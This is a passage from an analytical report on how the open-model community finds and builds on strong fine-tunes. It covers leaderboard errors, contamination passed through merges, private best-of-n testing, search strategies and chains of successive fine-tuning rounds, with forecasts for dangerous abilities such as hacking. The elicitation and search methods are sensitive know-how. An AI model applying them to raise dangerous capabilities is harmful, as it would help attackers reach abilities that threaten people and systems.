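| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 0.18 |

Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning greatly changes how well a model follows instructions but only modestly affects harder reasoning and specialised knowledge. If dangerous abilities behave like reasoning and knowledge, closely related models would have similar levels of them. But the final test used only 18 models, so its results are compatible with an overall correlation anywhere from zero to about 0.7. This correlation is also not ρ. A child model starts with its parent's weights, so their scores may be close because one person built on another's work rather than because two people separately copied the same recipe.

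Agreement on individual questions is different from correlation between overall results. If two fine-tunes are both right or both wrong on 95% of questions, their scores can differ by at most 5 points. Strong agreement among the descendants of one base model therefore limits the spread of their scores on that test, and so how far the best one can get ahead. It doesn't measure how much of the variation comes from a common cause, as ρ does.

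None of these studies isolates separate attempts by different people to fine-tune the same base model and measures how the resulting models' abilities vary together. This leaves ρ unmeasured for downstream attempts, so any value used in a forecast is an assumption.

To narrow down how much of the similarity comes from shared recipes, researchers could take one base model and several recipes, have many people apply each recipe independently, and test all the resulting models on new questions. If V is the variance between recipes and U is the variance among people using the same recipe, then two attempts with the same recipe have a correlation of V/(V + U). To measure the part common to every recipe, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on several base models. Leaderboards often keep each model's answers, which could provide some of the data, and Kim and colleagues urge the people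 who run leaderboards to track correlations continuously.

### Attempts that leave no public trace

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who publish their models and say how they made them, and those who don't may behave differently. About 85% of the popular sentiment models in *Model Hubs and Beyond* did not name their training data, and Li and colleagues' map of datasets can't include a source that its users conceal. Family trees of models also rely on disclosure. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models, identifies derivatives by a tag naming the parent model. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, note that model-sharing sites often lack effective ways to check such claims, and that someone can obscure a model's origin by fine-tuning it through several generations.

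When records are missing, some models that look independent may be close copies. An uploader who names no dataset may have used the most popular one. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, Google and Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

The people most likely to find something new have good reasons to keep their work private. A company may fine-tune on its own customer data, and a researcher with a better training method may want to keep the advantage. There is also less to copy in unusual domains. Li and colleagues found only 44 science datasets, against 285 general ones, and the science datasets drew only 16% of their sources from within science. People working on a specialised scientific task must either borrow data from other fields, which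 makes their attempts resemble everyone else's, or collect their own.

Dangerous tasks may divide people in the same way. Casual users will try whatever is public, so their attempts will be highly correlated, while a smaller number of determined people will build private datasets. The smaller group can still matter more, as in the earlier example of 900 people copying one recipe and 100 working independently. People who collect their own data may well also be more skilled on average.

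## How good fine-tunes are found: downloads, leaderboards and their errors

The maker of a strong fine-tune can use it at once, but other people must first find it among hundreds or thousands of uploads, usually using download counts or scores on public tests. Both are unreliable, which limits how much a community gains from its best fine-tunes. Their errors matter even more when people are choosing a model to build on.

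### Selection accuracy

Suppose a test gives each model a score equal to its true performance plus an error. If true performance has spread σ, and the errors are unrelated to it and have standard deviation τ, then the correlation between score and true performance is

r = σ / √(σ² + τ²)

This number is the selection accuracy. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one that measures only luck. With normal distributions, people who take the top scorer from n independent attempts get a model whose true performance is on average

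μ + r · σ · eₙ

Scores vary more than true performance, with a standard deviation of σ/r, so the top score is on average (σ/r) · eₙ above the mean. On average, only a fraction r² of that lead is real, so the top-scoring fine-tune's true performance is r · σ · eₙ above the mean.

In the hacking example, true performance has a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors in measured scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, selection accuracy is 0.6. The top scorer among a thousand independent attempts would score about 56%, but its true performance would be about 46%. The model with the best true performance, about 49.7%, would usually go unnoticed.

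Similar models are also harder to tell apart. If all attempts share half the variation and the errors stay the same size, selection accuracy within the group falls to 0.47 and the chosen model's true performance falls to about 43%.

Some errors are random, such as those that arise when a test has too few questions, and a longer test reduces them. Contamination, where test questions or close copies appear in a model's training data, is harder to remove because a model that has memorised the answers will get the same inflated score every time.

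### Popularity as a guide

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found 2.67 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. They excluded recent and very small ones, and only 7% of the remaining 967,002 had two or more likes. Users can sort models by likes or downloads, so popular models are easier to find and become more popular still. The rank correlation between likes and downloads is only moderate, at 0.36.

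Popular models had longer documentation, more code examples and more links. Wu and colleagues also trained a classifier on 31 features of each repository, none of them a test score. Given one model from the most downloaded tenth and one from the bottom 80%, it would rank the popular one higher 86% of the time. Much of a model's popularity is therefore predictable without knowing how well the model performs. This doesn't prove that users ignore quality, because careful developers may both write better documentation and train better models.

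Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, asked whether downloads go to the best models. They report that 0.0015% of models account for 95% of all downloads. That would be about 30 models, whereas *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that it took 2,875 models to account for half, so the exact figure is doubtful. Downloads are still clearly concentrated. More than 90% of the models get at most 15 downloads a month, and two official versions take over 80% of downloads among the descendants of Qwen2.5-3B.

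### Strong fine-tunes that few people use

Kahana and colleagues tested 2,026 models from four families, with each family descended from one popular open-weight model. For each family they selected the 300 most popular fine-tunes and 100 random ones, then did the same for adapters, though many of the selected models failed to download or run. They tested the rest on 2,500 questions, 500 each on science, common-sense reasoning, general knowledge, Python programming and grade-school mathematics (from GSM8K).

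A model counts as a hidden gem if it is outside the top 1% of its family by downloads, inside the top 1% by performance, and better than every model in the most downloaded 1%. Every family had a hidden gem for overall performance and one for each subject. The table compares these with the best of the popular models.

| Family | Models tested | Overall score, popular and best | Overall gain | Mathematics score, popular and best | Mathematics gain |
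|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 479 | 71.6%, 73.2% | 1.6 | 83.5%, 89.0% | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 650 | 78.3%, 79.1% | 0.8 | 89.7%, 92.1% | 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 280 | 55.6%, 69.6% | 14.0 | 40.6%, 80.7% | 40.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 617 | 71.3%, 74.7% | 3.4 | 83.2%, 96.0% | 12.8 |

Anyone relying on documentation would seldom have found these models. Of the 24 winners, 19 had no performance information in their documentation, and three had results only for Southeast Asian languages. One of the other two had results for Fortran, although it had won on Python.

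In every family and task that Kahana and colleagues plotted, the vast majority of models were more than 10% behind the best. A Llama derivative picked at random scored 60% overall, 11 points below the official version, which ranked about 41st of 617. Downloading the official model without considering the fine-tunes is therefore a sensible choice, though not the best one. In the Mistral family, however, many fine-tunes beat the official release. Mistral-7B dates from 2023, and later fine-tuners presumably had better training data than its developer.

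These gains should be discounted somewhat, because Kahana and colleagues used the same questions to pick the winners and to score them. If 50 fine-tunes were exactly as good as the popular model, and any two of them differed on 10% of questions, with one right and the other wrong, the top scorer would beat the average through luck alone by a little over 2 points on a 500-question test and by about 1 point on all 2,500 questions. Luck of this kind could explain most or all of the overall gains in the two Qwen families, but not the large gains in the Llama and Mistral families.

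Contamination could explain some of the larger gains. Kahana and colleagues report no check for it, and GSM8K is one of the most reused sources in Li and colleagues' map of fine-tuning datasets. Much of that reuse may be legitimate, because GSM8K has a separate set of training problems. But a model trained on thousands of very similar problems may improve less on other mathematics than on GSM8K.

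The model that scored 96% on mathematics is Nvidia's official fine-tune of Llama for mathematics, whose documentation reports results on the same test. A strong fine-tune can therefore be public and documented and still get few downloads, but this example is weak evidence of what people with ordinary resources can achieve.

The winners also can't be treated as the best of many independent attempts. In the Qwen2.5-7B family, the best programming models descend from an official version that the developer had already specialised for code, so their lead comes partly from a better starting point and partly from the luck of many attempts.

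### The Open LLM Leaderboard

A leaderboard can identify good models that few people have downloaded, because it tests every model the same way. The most important one for outside fine-tuners was the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face started in 2023. Hugging Face staff had tried to compare published models and found that developers reported scores without code to reproduce them, often using prompts that suited their own model. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the leaderboard gave every model the same questions in the same order. Anyone could submit a model, and Hugging Face tested it on spare capacity in its own computing cluster.

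The details of a test can change a model's score a lot. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes an early dispute over LLaMA, then the top model, whose leaderboard score on the general-knowledge test MMLU was much lower than the score in its developer's paper. Using the same procedure for every model makes the scores comparable, though not necessarily correct.

The leaderboard soon guided the community's work. More than 2 million people visited it in ten months, and about 300,000 used it each month. One user wrote in a discussion on the site that new models were hard to discover on Hugging Face, so people used the leaderboard to find them. They then fine-tuned the top-ranked models, or merged them by combining their weights without further training.

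By the end of 2023, many of the top models on the leaderboard were merges. In *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, the user ajibawa-2023 complained that after someone had put a lot of effort into a full fine-tune, others would merge it with another model and overtake it. Another user described people uploading several versions within days of each other to gain a fraction of a point. Hugging Face declined to create a separate leaderboard because some merges were good, but it added a tag for merged models. The tag relied on uploaders being honest. Staff also said they would like to know each model's "level" (the number of fine-tuning or merging steps between it and a pretrained model), but they had no good way to find out.

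### Contamination passed from model to model

Several of the models at the top had seen test questions in training. TruthfulQA, one of the leaderboard's tests, checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Some of its prompts appeared in UltraFeedback and Nectar, two datasets used to train models to prefer better answers. The user natolambert had warned about UltraFeedback in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*. The leaderboard's staff asked for a list of affected models and later closed the discussion for inactivity.

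The problem came up again in December 2023, when HDiffusion's *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* listed ten suspect models from the leaderboard's top 20. Many had not been trained on the contaminated data themselves. One line of descent began with LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO, which was trained on Nectar. Different users then merged it into trinity-v1, based go-bruins-v2.1.1 on trinity-v1, and used go-bruins in GreenNodeLM-v3olet-7B. Two other models were listed by mistake, because one had used a cleaned version of UltraFeedback and the other descended from that model.

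Hugging Face staff ran a contamination test, confirmed the problem and flagged the models, hiding them from the default view. They couldn't easily check the rest of the leaderboard, because the test needed detailed model outputs that earlier evaluations had not saved. One person found that a merge they had just submitted contained go-bruins and asked how to withdraw it. Others pointed to merges of merges, with eight or more models in their ancestry.

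A second case spread further. In *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, rishiraj traced several popular merges back to Marcoroni-7B-v3. Users suspected this model because it scored 5 points higher on TruthfulQA than the model it came from. Hugging Face had not flagged it when its maker deleted it, and its descendants remained on the leaderboard. Two were by mlabonne, who had also written widely used teaching material on building language models. When other users pointed out the connection, mlabonne said all these models should be flagged and began rebuilding from cleaner ones.

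Users never proved that Marcoroni was contaminated. Hugging Face staff called the case a metadata problem, since they could not force people to declare a model's training data or parent models.

Users soon spread known contamination by merging a model called Turdus into their own models, even though its maker had openly described it as a "less contaminated version". According to *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, every model with 7 billion parameters that ranked above mlabonne's NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. NeuralBeagle14-7B was itself descended from Marcoroni.

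Memorised test answers can pass from a model to the models built from it, so repeated selection on the same test keeps favouring models that have them. Lucky scores on a short test are easier to catch, because models built from a model that was only lucky will probably score lower.

Contaminated models could still be useful. Several users found go-bruins the best model of its size for humour and dialogue, and mlabonne thought the merges really performed better than clean models. One critic guessed that go-bruins' average score should have been about 66 instead of 75, still very good for its size. The leaderboard could not separate real improvement from memorised answers.

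### New tests and the end of the leaderboard

Hugging Face replaced all the tests on its leaderboard in June 2024. It explained that models had reached human level on some of them, that others contained errors, and that GSM8K and TruthfulQA had ended up in fine-tuning datasets. Version 2 used harder tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. Some models moved as many as 59 places in the rankings, according to the newsletter article *Challenging Human-Level Models*.

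The change exposed errors in both directions. Some models with high scores on GSM8K scored almost nothing on the new mathematics test, a set of hard competition problems. Contamination could explain this, but so could the harder problems, the strict answer format, and the tendency of some chat models to write too much. Other models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, did quite well on the new test but had scored zero on GSM8K only because the old test cut off answers at a colon. While that error lasted, anyone choosing a model by its GSM8K score would have passed over them.

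New tests soon become contaminated if their questions are public. The new mathematics problems came from MATH, which fine-tuning datasets reuse even more than GSM8K. Like GSM8K, MATH has separate training problems, but so much reuse gives people many chances to train on material close to the test problems.

Hugging Face also began to rely more on human judgement. Users could vote on which models to test first, and staff marked a selection of trusted developers. This was partly because some of the top models were experiments that few people used, built in more than 20 successive steps of fine-tuning or merging. Hugging Face warns in its *Leaderboards documentation* that merged models' scores tend to overstate their performance. The leaderboard now hid merged models by default, and gate369, in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, objected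 that this grouped honest merges with flagged and deleted models. Hiding merges also gave people a reason not to tag their models as merged, and *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* records a complaint that some people didn't.

In March 2025, burtenshaw announced on the site that the leaderboard was retired and recommended several specialised ones instead. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists it as archived, with over 11,000 models evaluated. One user replied that outside developers now had nowhere to compare their work with everyone else's.

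A partial replacement came in February 2026. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes a system in which each test's page hosts a leaderboard and collects scores from the pages of individual models. The scores have a public history, and each test comes with a specification of how to run it. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* calls the system decentralised. It no longer depends on one operator testing every submission, so even a good fine-tune will not appear unless someone reports a score for it.

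### Repeated attempts at the same test

People can overfit a test without seeing its questions by submitting often and keeping whatever scores well. For example, someone could submit 100 sets of coin flips to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers. Most sets would score within a few points of 50%. If the person then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote across all 100 sets for each question, the combined answers will score about 60%. The person has learned nothing about the subject, though, and would still score about 50% on new questions.

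In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a remedy for machine learning competitions, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also describes. The leaderboard starts by showing the worst possible error rate. It changes to a submission's error rate only if that rate is lower than the displayed one by more than a set margin. The person submitting coin flips would soon stop learning anything, because hardly any of those submissions would beat the displayed rate by the margin.

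Blum and Hardt proved that their method keeps the displayed results close to the true ones even when participants use earlier feedback to choose each submission. The method also worked well on real submissions to a Kaggle competition. It offers less protection if one person opens many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed to keep errors within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

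The Ladder would not have protected the Open LLM Leaderboard, because it limits what people learn from their scores, and the leaderboard's questions were already public. Anyone could practise on them or train on them by accident. Private questions would have helped more. *Brainstorming*, a proposal on the leaderboard's discussion page, suggested testing all models on 20 new secret questions every two weeks and publishing the questions afterwards. Models trained on old questions would then stand out because their scores would drop on new ones. But a score based on 20 questions is very noisy, so the system would have needed months of results to rank similar models.

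Similarity between models offers some protection against overfitting to a test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) found that image classifiers make such similar predictions that a test set stays reliable for longer than the number of models tested on it would suggest. When two models answer almost every question the same way, chance raises or lowers their scores together, so testing the second adds little risk of a fluke result. For example, if two models with 75% accuracy make independent mistakes, exactly one of them will be right on 37.5% of questions. If that figure is 10% instead, the random error in the difference between their scores is about half as large.

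Similarity among fine-tunes therefore reduces false winners as well as lowering the best real result. This partly offsets the difficulty of telling similar models apart. Mania and colleagues studied image models, so the size of the effect may differ for language models. Similarity also doesn't protect against contamination. If every fine-tune was trained on the same test questions, all their scores rise and the ranking may hardly change, but if only some were, those are likely to rank highest.

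### Scores that developers keep to themselves

Readers can allow for luck in a score only if they know how many attempts were made to get it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies were keeping this number private on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. These companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

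In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that choosing the best of ten versions raised the expected score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes. Some of the gain would be real if the versions differed in quality. But they also submitted identical copies of a model and got different scores, and any gain from keeping the higher of those scores is luck. With 27 identical copies, the top score would be about two standard errors too high on average.

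A leaderboard score may belong to a different model from the one people can download. Chatbot Arena said in April 2025 that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Arena then added the downloadable version and changed its rules.

Companies with more entries also collect more of the public's questions, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. This gain may not carry over to questions unlike the Arena's.

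The Arena was also more likely to drop open models. Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly stopped testing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. About 64% of the quiet removals were open models. The Arena estimates a model's strength from its wins and losses against other models, so removing some models can make the remaining scores less reliable.

Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclose this. Their main proposals are that the Arena permanently publish every score and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, such as three. Both are easy to check and would apply to any leaderboard. The same concern applies to outside fine-tuners, who can train twenty versions, test them privately and upload only the top scorer.

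### Searching with a private test

Someone who wants the best fine-tune for a particular purpose can download the candidates and test them instead of trusting a leaderboard, but a short test will often mislead them. Kahana and colleagues gave each Llama derivative 50 questions and picked the top scorer. On average, the chosen model scored 70.5% on the full set of 2,500 questions, slightly worse than the official model's 71.3%. With hundreds of candidates, a mediocre model that got lucky on the 50 questions often beat the good ones.

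Dividing the same number of questions unevenly among the models worked much better. Every model first answered the same 30 questions, so that none had an easier set, and only the top 100 went on. Each later round gave the remaining models about twice as many questions and dropped the weaker half. The chosen Llama model scored 73.6% on average, against 74.7% for the best available. In each of the four families, the chosen model's average rank was between second and fourth.

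For the Llama family this takes about 31,000 short answers, which is well within the means of a small company or a determined individual. The first person to search systematically therefore has a good chance of finding a strong fine-tune with few downloads, and can then tell everyone else.

Searching for a dangerous ability this way would be harder. The searcher needs tasks with results that are easy to check. Running a program shows whether it can break into a test computer, but checking instructions for making a weapon may take weeks in a laboratory. The method also works best when good models succeed often. If the best available fine-tune completes only 1% of the tasks, it has a 74% chance of failing all 30 in the first round, and will then look no better than hundreds of models that can't do them at all.

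## Building on an earlier fine-tune: gains over successive rounds

Anyone who finds a strong fine-tune can use it as the starting point for another. Suppose a hundred people each modify the same model, a leaderboard scores the results, and the next hundred people all start from the top scorer. Each cycle is a round. People in the second round keep the first winner's gains and try to add to them.

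How much of a gain carries over to the next round depends on whether people reuse the weights or the recipe. Suppose a hundred people each try a different recipe, half the variance in their results comes from the recipes and half from luck, and the best result is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Someone who downloads the winning weights starts at 2.51, while someone who reruns the winning recipe on the base model gets only about 1.25 on average, because the winning result probably came from good luck as well as a good recipe.

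A model's weights also carry traces of earlier training. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, found that this effect persists when the model is fine-tuned again on other tasks. Using the training examples, they correctly identified a model's parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing in most of their family trees of models.

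A recipe has a different advantage because it can work on other models. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same reinforcement-learning settings to two small reasoning models. Average accuracy on nine mathematics tests rose from 38% to 55% for one model and from 57% to 64% for the other.

### The arithmetic of rounds

Suppose there are K rounds with m attempts in each, and σₖ is the spread in round k. Assume for now that people always recognise the best result, and that an average attempt leaves its starting model neither better nor worse. Each winner is then σₖ · eₘ above its starting point, so after K rounds

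expected best = μ + eₘ · (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_K)

In a single round of 1,000 independent attempts, the best is expected to score 3.24 spreads above the mean. Suppose the same attempts are split into ten rounds of 100, with each round building on the best result of the last, and the spread halves each time because later people find less left to improve. The ten spreads then add up to just under twice the first, and the expected total gain is 5.01 first-round spreads. On the hacking test, with a mean of 40% and a first-round spread of 3 points, the ten rounds would reach 55%, compared with 49.7% for the single round.

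If each round keeps a share q of the previous round's spread, the spreads add up to σ₁ · (1 − q^K)/(1 − q). Ten rounds of 100 break even with a single round of 1,000 when

2.51 · (1 − q¹⁰)/(1 − q) = 3.24

which gives q ≈ 0.23. Ten rounds therefore win if each one keeps more than about 23% of the previous spread. Two rounds of 500 win if the second keeps more than 7%.

| How 1,000 attempts are divided | Each round keeps 20% of the spread | Keeps 50% | Keeps 80% |
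|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round of 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 2 rounds of 500 | 3.64 | 4.56 | 5.47 |
| 5 rounds of 200 | 3.43 | 5.32 | 9.23 |
| 10 rounds of 100 | 3.13 | 5.01 | 11.19 |

Successive rounds work well because the expected best result in a round depends only weakly on the number of attempts. Cutting a round from 1,000 attempts to 100 lowers its gain by less than a quarter, and each extra round adds another gain. A few rounds bring most of the benefit unless the spread of results shrinks very slowly from round to round.

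### Choosing and copying the leader

In practice, people choose the leader from imperfect scores. With a selection accuracy of 0.7, each round delivers only 70% of its possible gain, and the ten-round chain in which the spread halves each round reaches 3.51. Picking the best of a thousand separate attempts with the same accuracy gives 2.27. If the best model only has to exist, perhaps in the hands of someone who can see for themselves that it works, the figure is still 3.24.

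Assuming constant selection accuracy favors the chain. If the test's errors stay the same size while the spread halves each round, accuracy falls from 0.70 in the first round to 0.44 in the second and 0.24 in the third. The chain then reaches about 2.5, which is above 2.27 but well below 3.24. To keep accuracy at 0.70 in the fifth round, when the spread is a sixteenth of its original size, the test would need 256 times as many questions.

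Similarity between attempts doesn't by itself favour either approach. If every pair of attempts in a round has correlation ρ, the gain from that round is multiplied by √(1−ρ), whether it is one round in a chain or a single round of a thousand separate attempts. At ρ = 0.5, the chain reaches 3.54 and the single round 2.29, so the chain is still about 55% ahead.

The ratio changes if copying the leader makes later attempts more alike. People who start from the leader's weights may also reuse its data and settings. If the correlation is 0.5 in the first round and 0.9 in every later one, the chain reaches only 2.56. However, these averages don't account for people's ability to build on a popular new recipe if it turns out well and go back to the old leader if it turns out badly.

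### How long real chains are

Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links on Hugging Face between a model and a fine-tune of it, 40,922 chains of two such links, and 10,965 chains of three. Each fine-tune in these counts has one parent, so every chain of a given length ends in a different model. About 79% of the fine-tunes therefore start from a model with no recorded parent, about 16% are two steps away from such a model, and just under 6% are three or more steps away.

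Even chains this short can bring most of the gain. If 1,000 attempts divide in the same proportions, with 786 in the first round, 157 in the second and 57 in the third, and the spread halves each round, the expected best model is about 5.1 first-round spreads above the first-round average. This assumes that everyone in a later round starts from the best earlier model, but the links don't show whether they do. Someone who builds on an average fine-tune gains nothing from the earlier rounds.

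A few lineages are far longer, at nearly 40 generations. That figure includes merged models, for which Laufer and colleagues followed only the first parent listed. If the number of chains kept falling at the rate it does between two links and three, only about one model on the site would be ten steps deep, so lineages this long are exceptional. Ordinary chains may be longer than they look, because a step is missed when an uploader names the original base model instead of the fine-tune they used.

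The results table that Hugging Face published for the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard lists each model's generation, from 0 to 10, beside its scores. The generation column is too unreliable to show whether later generations score higher. Dracarys-72B-Instruct is labelled a fine-tune but placed in generation 0 and listed as its own base. Smaug-72B is in generation 1, as a child of MoMo-72B-lora-1.8.7-DPO, whose name shows that it is already a fine-tune. Comparing average scores by generation would therefore count many late models as early ones.

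One lineage at the top of that leaderboard developed in rounds. dnhkng (2026), in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, describes making a version of Qwen2-72B run a block of seven middle layers twice, without changing any weights, and the resulting model took first place. According to the model's Hugging Face page, that version was another user's fine-tune, and the same user then fine-tuned dnhkng's model and took first place in turn.

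Overfitting to the leaderboard is a less likely explanation here than usual, because dnhkng reports in *LLM Neuroanatomy II* that he chose the layers using hard mathematics questions and a separate test, EQ-Bench. The top four models in 2026 were still descendants of this one, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because the leaderboard had closed in March 2025 and newer models never competed.

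### A lineage of reasoning models

A chain of small reasoning models shows what successive steps can add. It begins with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an open-weight mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Another Chinese company, DeepSeek, fine-tuned it to make R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the training data was about 800,000 examples prepared from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

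Researchers at Nvidia then continued with reinforcement learning. They made ProRL-V1 in May 2025, trained it further into ProRL-V2 in August, and started BroRL from that model in October. The table gives the average share of problems each model solves per try, over repeated tries, on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students.

| Model | Starting point | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
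|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | none in this chain | 11.3% | 5.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.9% | 22.4% |
| ProRL-V2 | R1-Distill, through ProRL-V1 | 51.9% | 35.7% |
| BroRL | ProRL-V2 | 57.5% | 36.9% |
| JustRL | R1-Distill, in a separate run | 52.6% | 38.8% |

The first row comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). The other rows come from He and colleagues, who took BroRL's scores from its developers' report. Part of the first jump occurs because Hochlehnert and colleagues had to limit Qwen2.5-Math to much shorter answers than the later models could write.

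The gains shrank over successive rounds. The two ProRL steps together added 22 points on the 2024 problems and 13 on the 2025 ones. BroRL added about 6 and 1, although it used nearly 60% of the lineage's reinforcement-learning budget, measured by He and colleagues' estimate of the text generated in training. These scores come from one company's successive versions, not from the winners of many attempts, so the decline doesn't measure how fast the spread shrinks between rounds.

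JustRL is a useful comparison because it started again from R1-Distill and trained in one stage with fixed settings. With about half of ProRL-V2's training budget, it averaged 54.9% over nine mathematics tests, against 53.1% for ProRL-V2. It beat BroRL on three of the five tests for which both have scores. These comparisons somewhat favour JustRL because it trained only on mathematics, while the Nvidia models also trained on code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions.

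A good single run can therefore match a chain of three. But JustRL came out after the others and used a public dataset, a public answer checker and a known method for keeping training stable. It reused other people's knowledge but not their latest weights, and in this case that worked about as well. This makes it harder for a developer to prevent cumulative progress by keeping one strong fine-tune private. BroRL's developers had not released its weights, so outsiders could copy its method but not continue from the model.

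Rounds also take time. The three Nvidia steps came two to four months apart, counting from R1-Distill's release in January 2025. At that pace, ten rounds would take more than two years. JustRL alone used 32 graphics processors for about 15 days, or roughly 11,500 processor-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the original ProRL run at 16,000 processor-hours.

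A single developer can work in rounds as well. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained R1 itself in four stages, each producing material for the next: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning on the resulting model's best answers, and reinforcement learning again.

### Which gains survived retesting

Before the ProRL models came out, Hochlehnert and colleagues had retested many reasoning models under identical conditions and found that most reported gains from reinforcement learning were small or absent. The AIME sets they used have only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Scores on the small tests had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points when only the random seed, which controls the randomness in a model's answers, was changed. Changing the hardware moved one model's score by up to 8 points. They therefore averaged ten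 runs for each model on the smallest tests.

When a separate group retested nine models made from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by reinforcement learning, they scored on average only 2.6 points above their parent on AIME 2024 and 1.8 points above it on AIME 2025. The average includes two models whose developers were mainly trying to shorten the answers. Two others, II-Thought and FastCuRL, improved modestly on the 2024 problems but not significantly on the 2025 ones. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly, gaining about 8 points on both.

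For a community that works in rounds, DeepScaleR matters more than the other eight models because people need only one good model to build on. It scored highest on both AIME tests, so anyone who chose by the ten-run average would have found it. Choosing after one run per model would have been much riskier. Based on the variation in these scores, selection accuracy is estimated at roughly 0.6 with one run and 0.9 with ten. The estimate is rough because there are only nine models, and it doesn't account for errors that repeat in every run, such as contamination.

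Some gains disappeared on new problems even after averaging. LIMR, a fine-tune of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 30.7% on AIME 2024 against its parent's 20.7%, but 7.8% on AIME 2025 against its parent's 8.7%. Another fine-tune, SimpleRL-Zoo, scored much lower than LIMR on AIME 2024 but higher on AIME 2025, at 10.7%. People who picked their next starting point by the 2024 score would have chosen LIMR and gained little or nothing on the newer problems.

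Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers from stronger models held up better. OpenThinker, a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, raised the score on AIME 2024 from 12.3% to 30.5% and on AIME 2025 from 7.3% to 26.0%. Its successor, OpenThinker2, reached 53.0% and 41.0% but did worse than OpenThinker on three other tests, including a set of olympiad problems where it scored 46.9% against OpenThinker's 55.6%. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect its developers had fitted their choice of data too closely to particular tests.

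The reassessment was right to discount most of the early claims, but it doesn't show that further reinforcement learning adds little. He et al. later averaged scores over 32 attempts at each AIME problem and found ProRL-V2 far ahead of R1-Distill, by a margin much too large to be due to chance. ProRL-V2 also led by 6 to 16 points on three other contests from 2025. He et al. were presenting a rival model, so they had no reason to overstate ProRL-V2's performance.

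### Why later rounds add less

Reinforcement learning often makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared DeepScaleR with its parent on AIME 2024 and found that it led by 9 points with one try per problem but by only 0.2 with ten. By contrast, s1.1-7B, a supervised fine-tune that learned from a stronger model's answers, led its parent by 5.7 points with one try and 13.5 with ten. So a chain of reinforcement-learning steps may run out of abilities to strengthen unless someone adds new information. An attacker who can make many tries and check the results would also gain less from such a chain than the usual single-try scores suggest.

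However, a model can plateau before it reaches its limit. When Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, kept training ProRL-V2 in the same way, it stopped improving after about 3,000 steps and then got worse. It began to improve again when they returned to the same weights, had it make 512 tries at each problem instead of 16, and allowed longer answers. A developer whose elicitation run levels off may likewise be able to improve the model further by changing the training recipe.

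Further fine-tuning can also improve models that are already strong. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) starts with an Nvidia model that had already been through the usual training that follows initial training on text. Reinforcement learning on one more set of programming tasks raised its score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a software-engineering test, from 86.9% to 92.1%, removing about 40% of the remaining failures.

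Later training can also damage earlier skills. Liu and colleagues describe one way this happens in reinforcement learning. If most of a model's sampled answers to a problem earn a reward, the update tends to make every answer outside the sample less likely, including other correct ones. A correct answer that the model gives 1% of the time has an 85% chance of being absent from a sample of 16 answers, and a less than 1% chance of being absent from a sample of 512. Their mathematical analysis covers only a single simplified update, but in their simulation the losses disappeared when the sample was very large.

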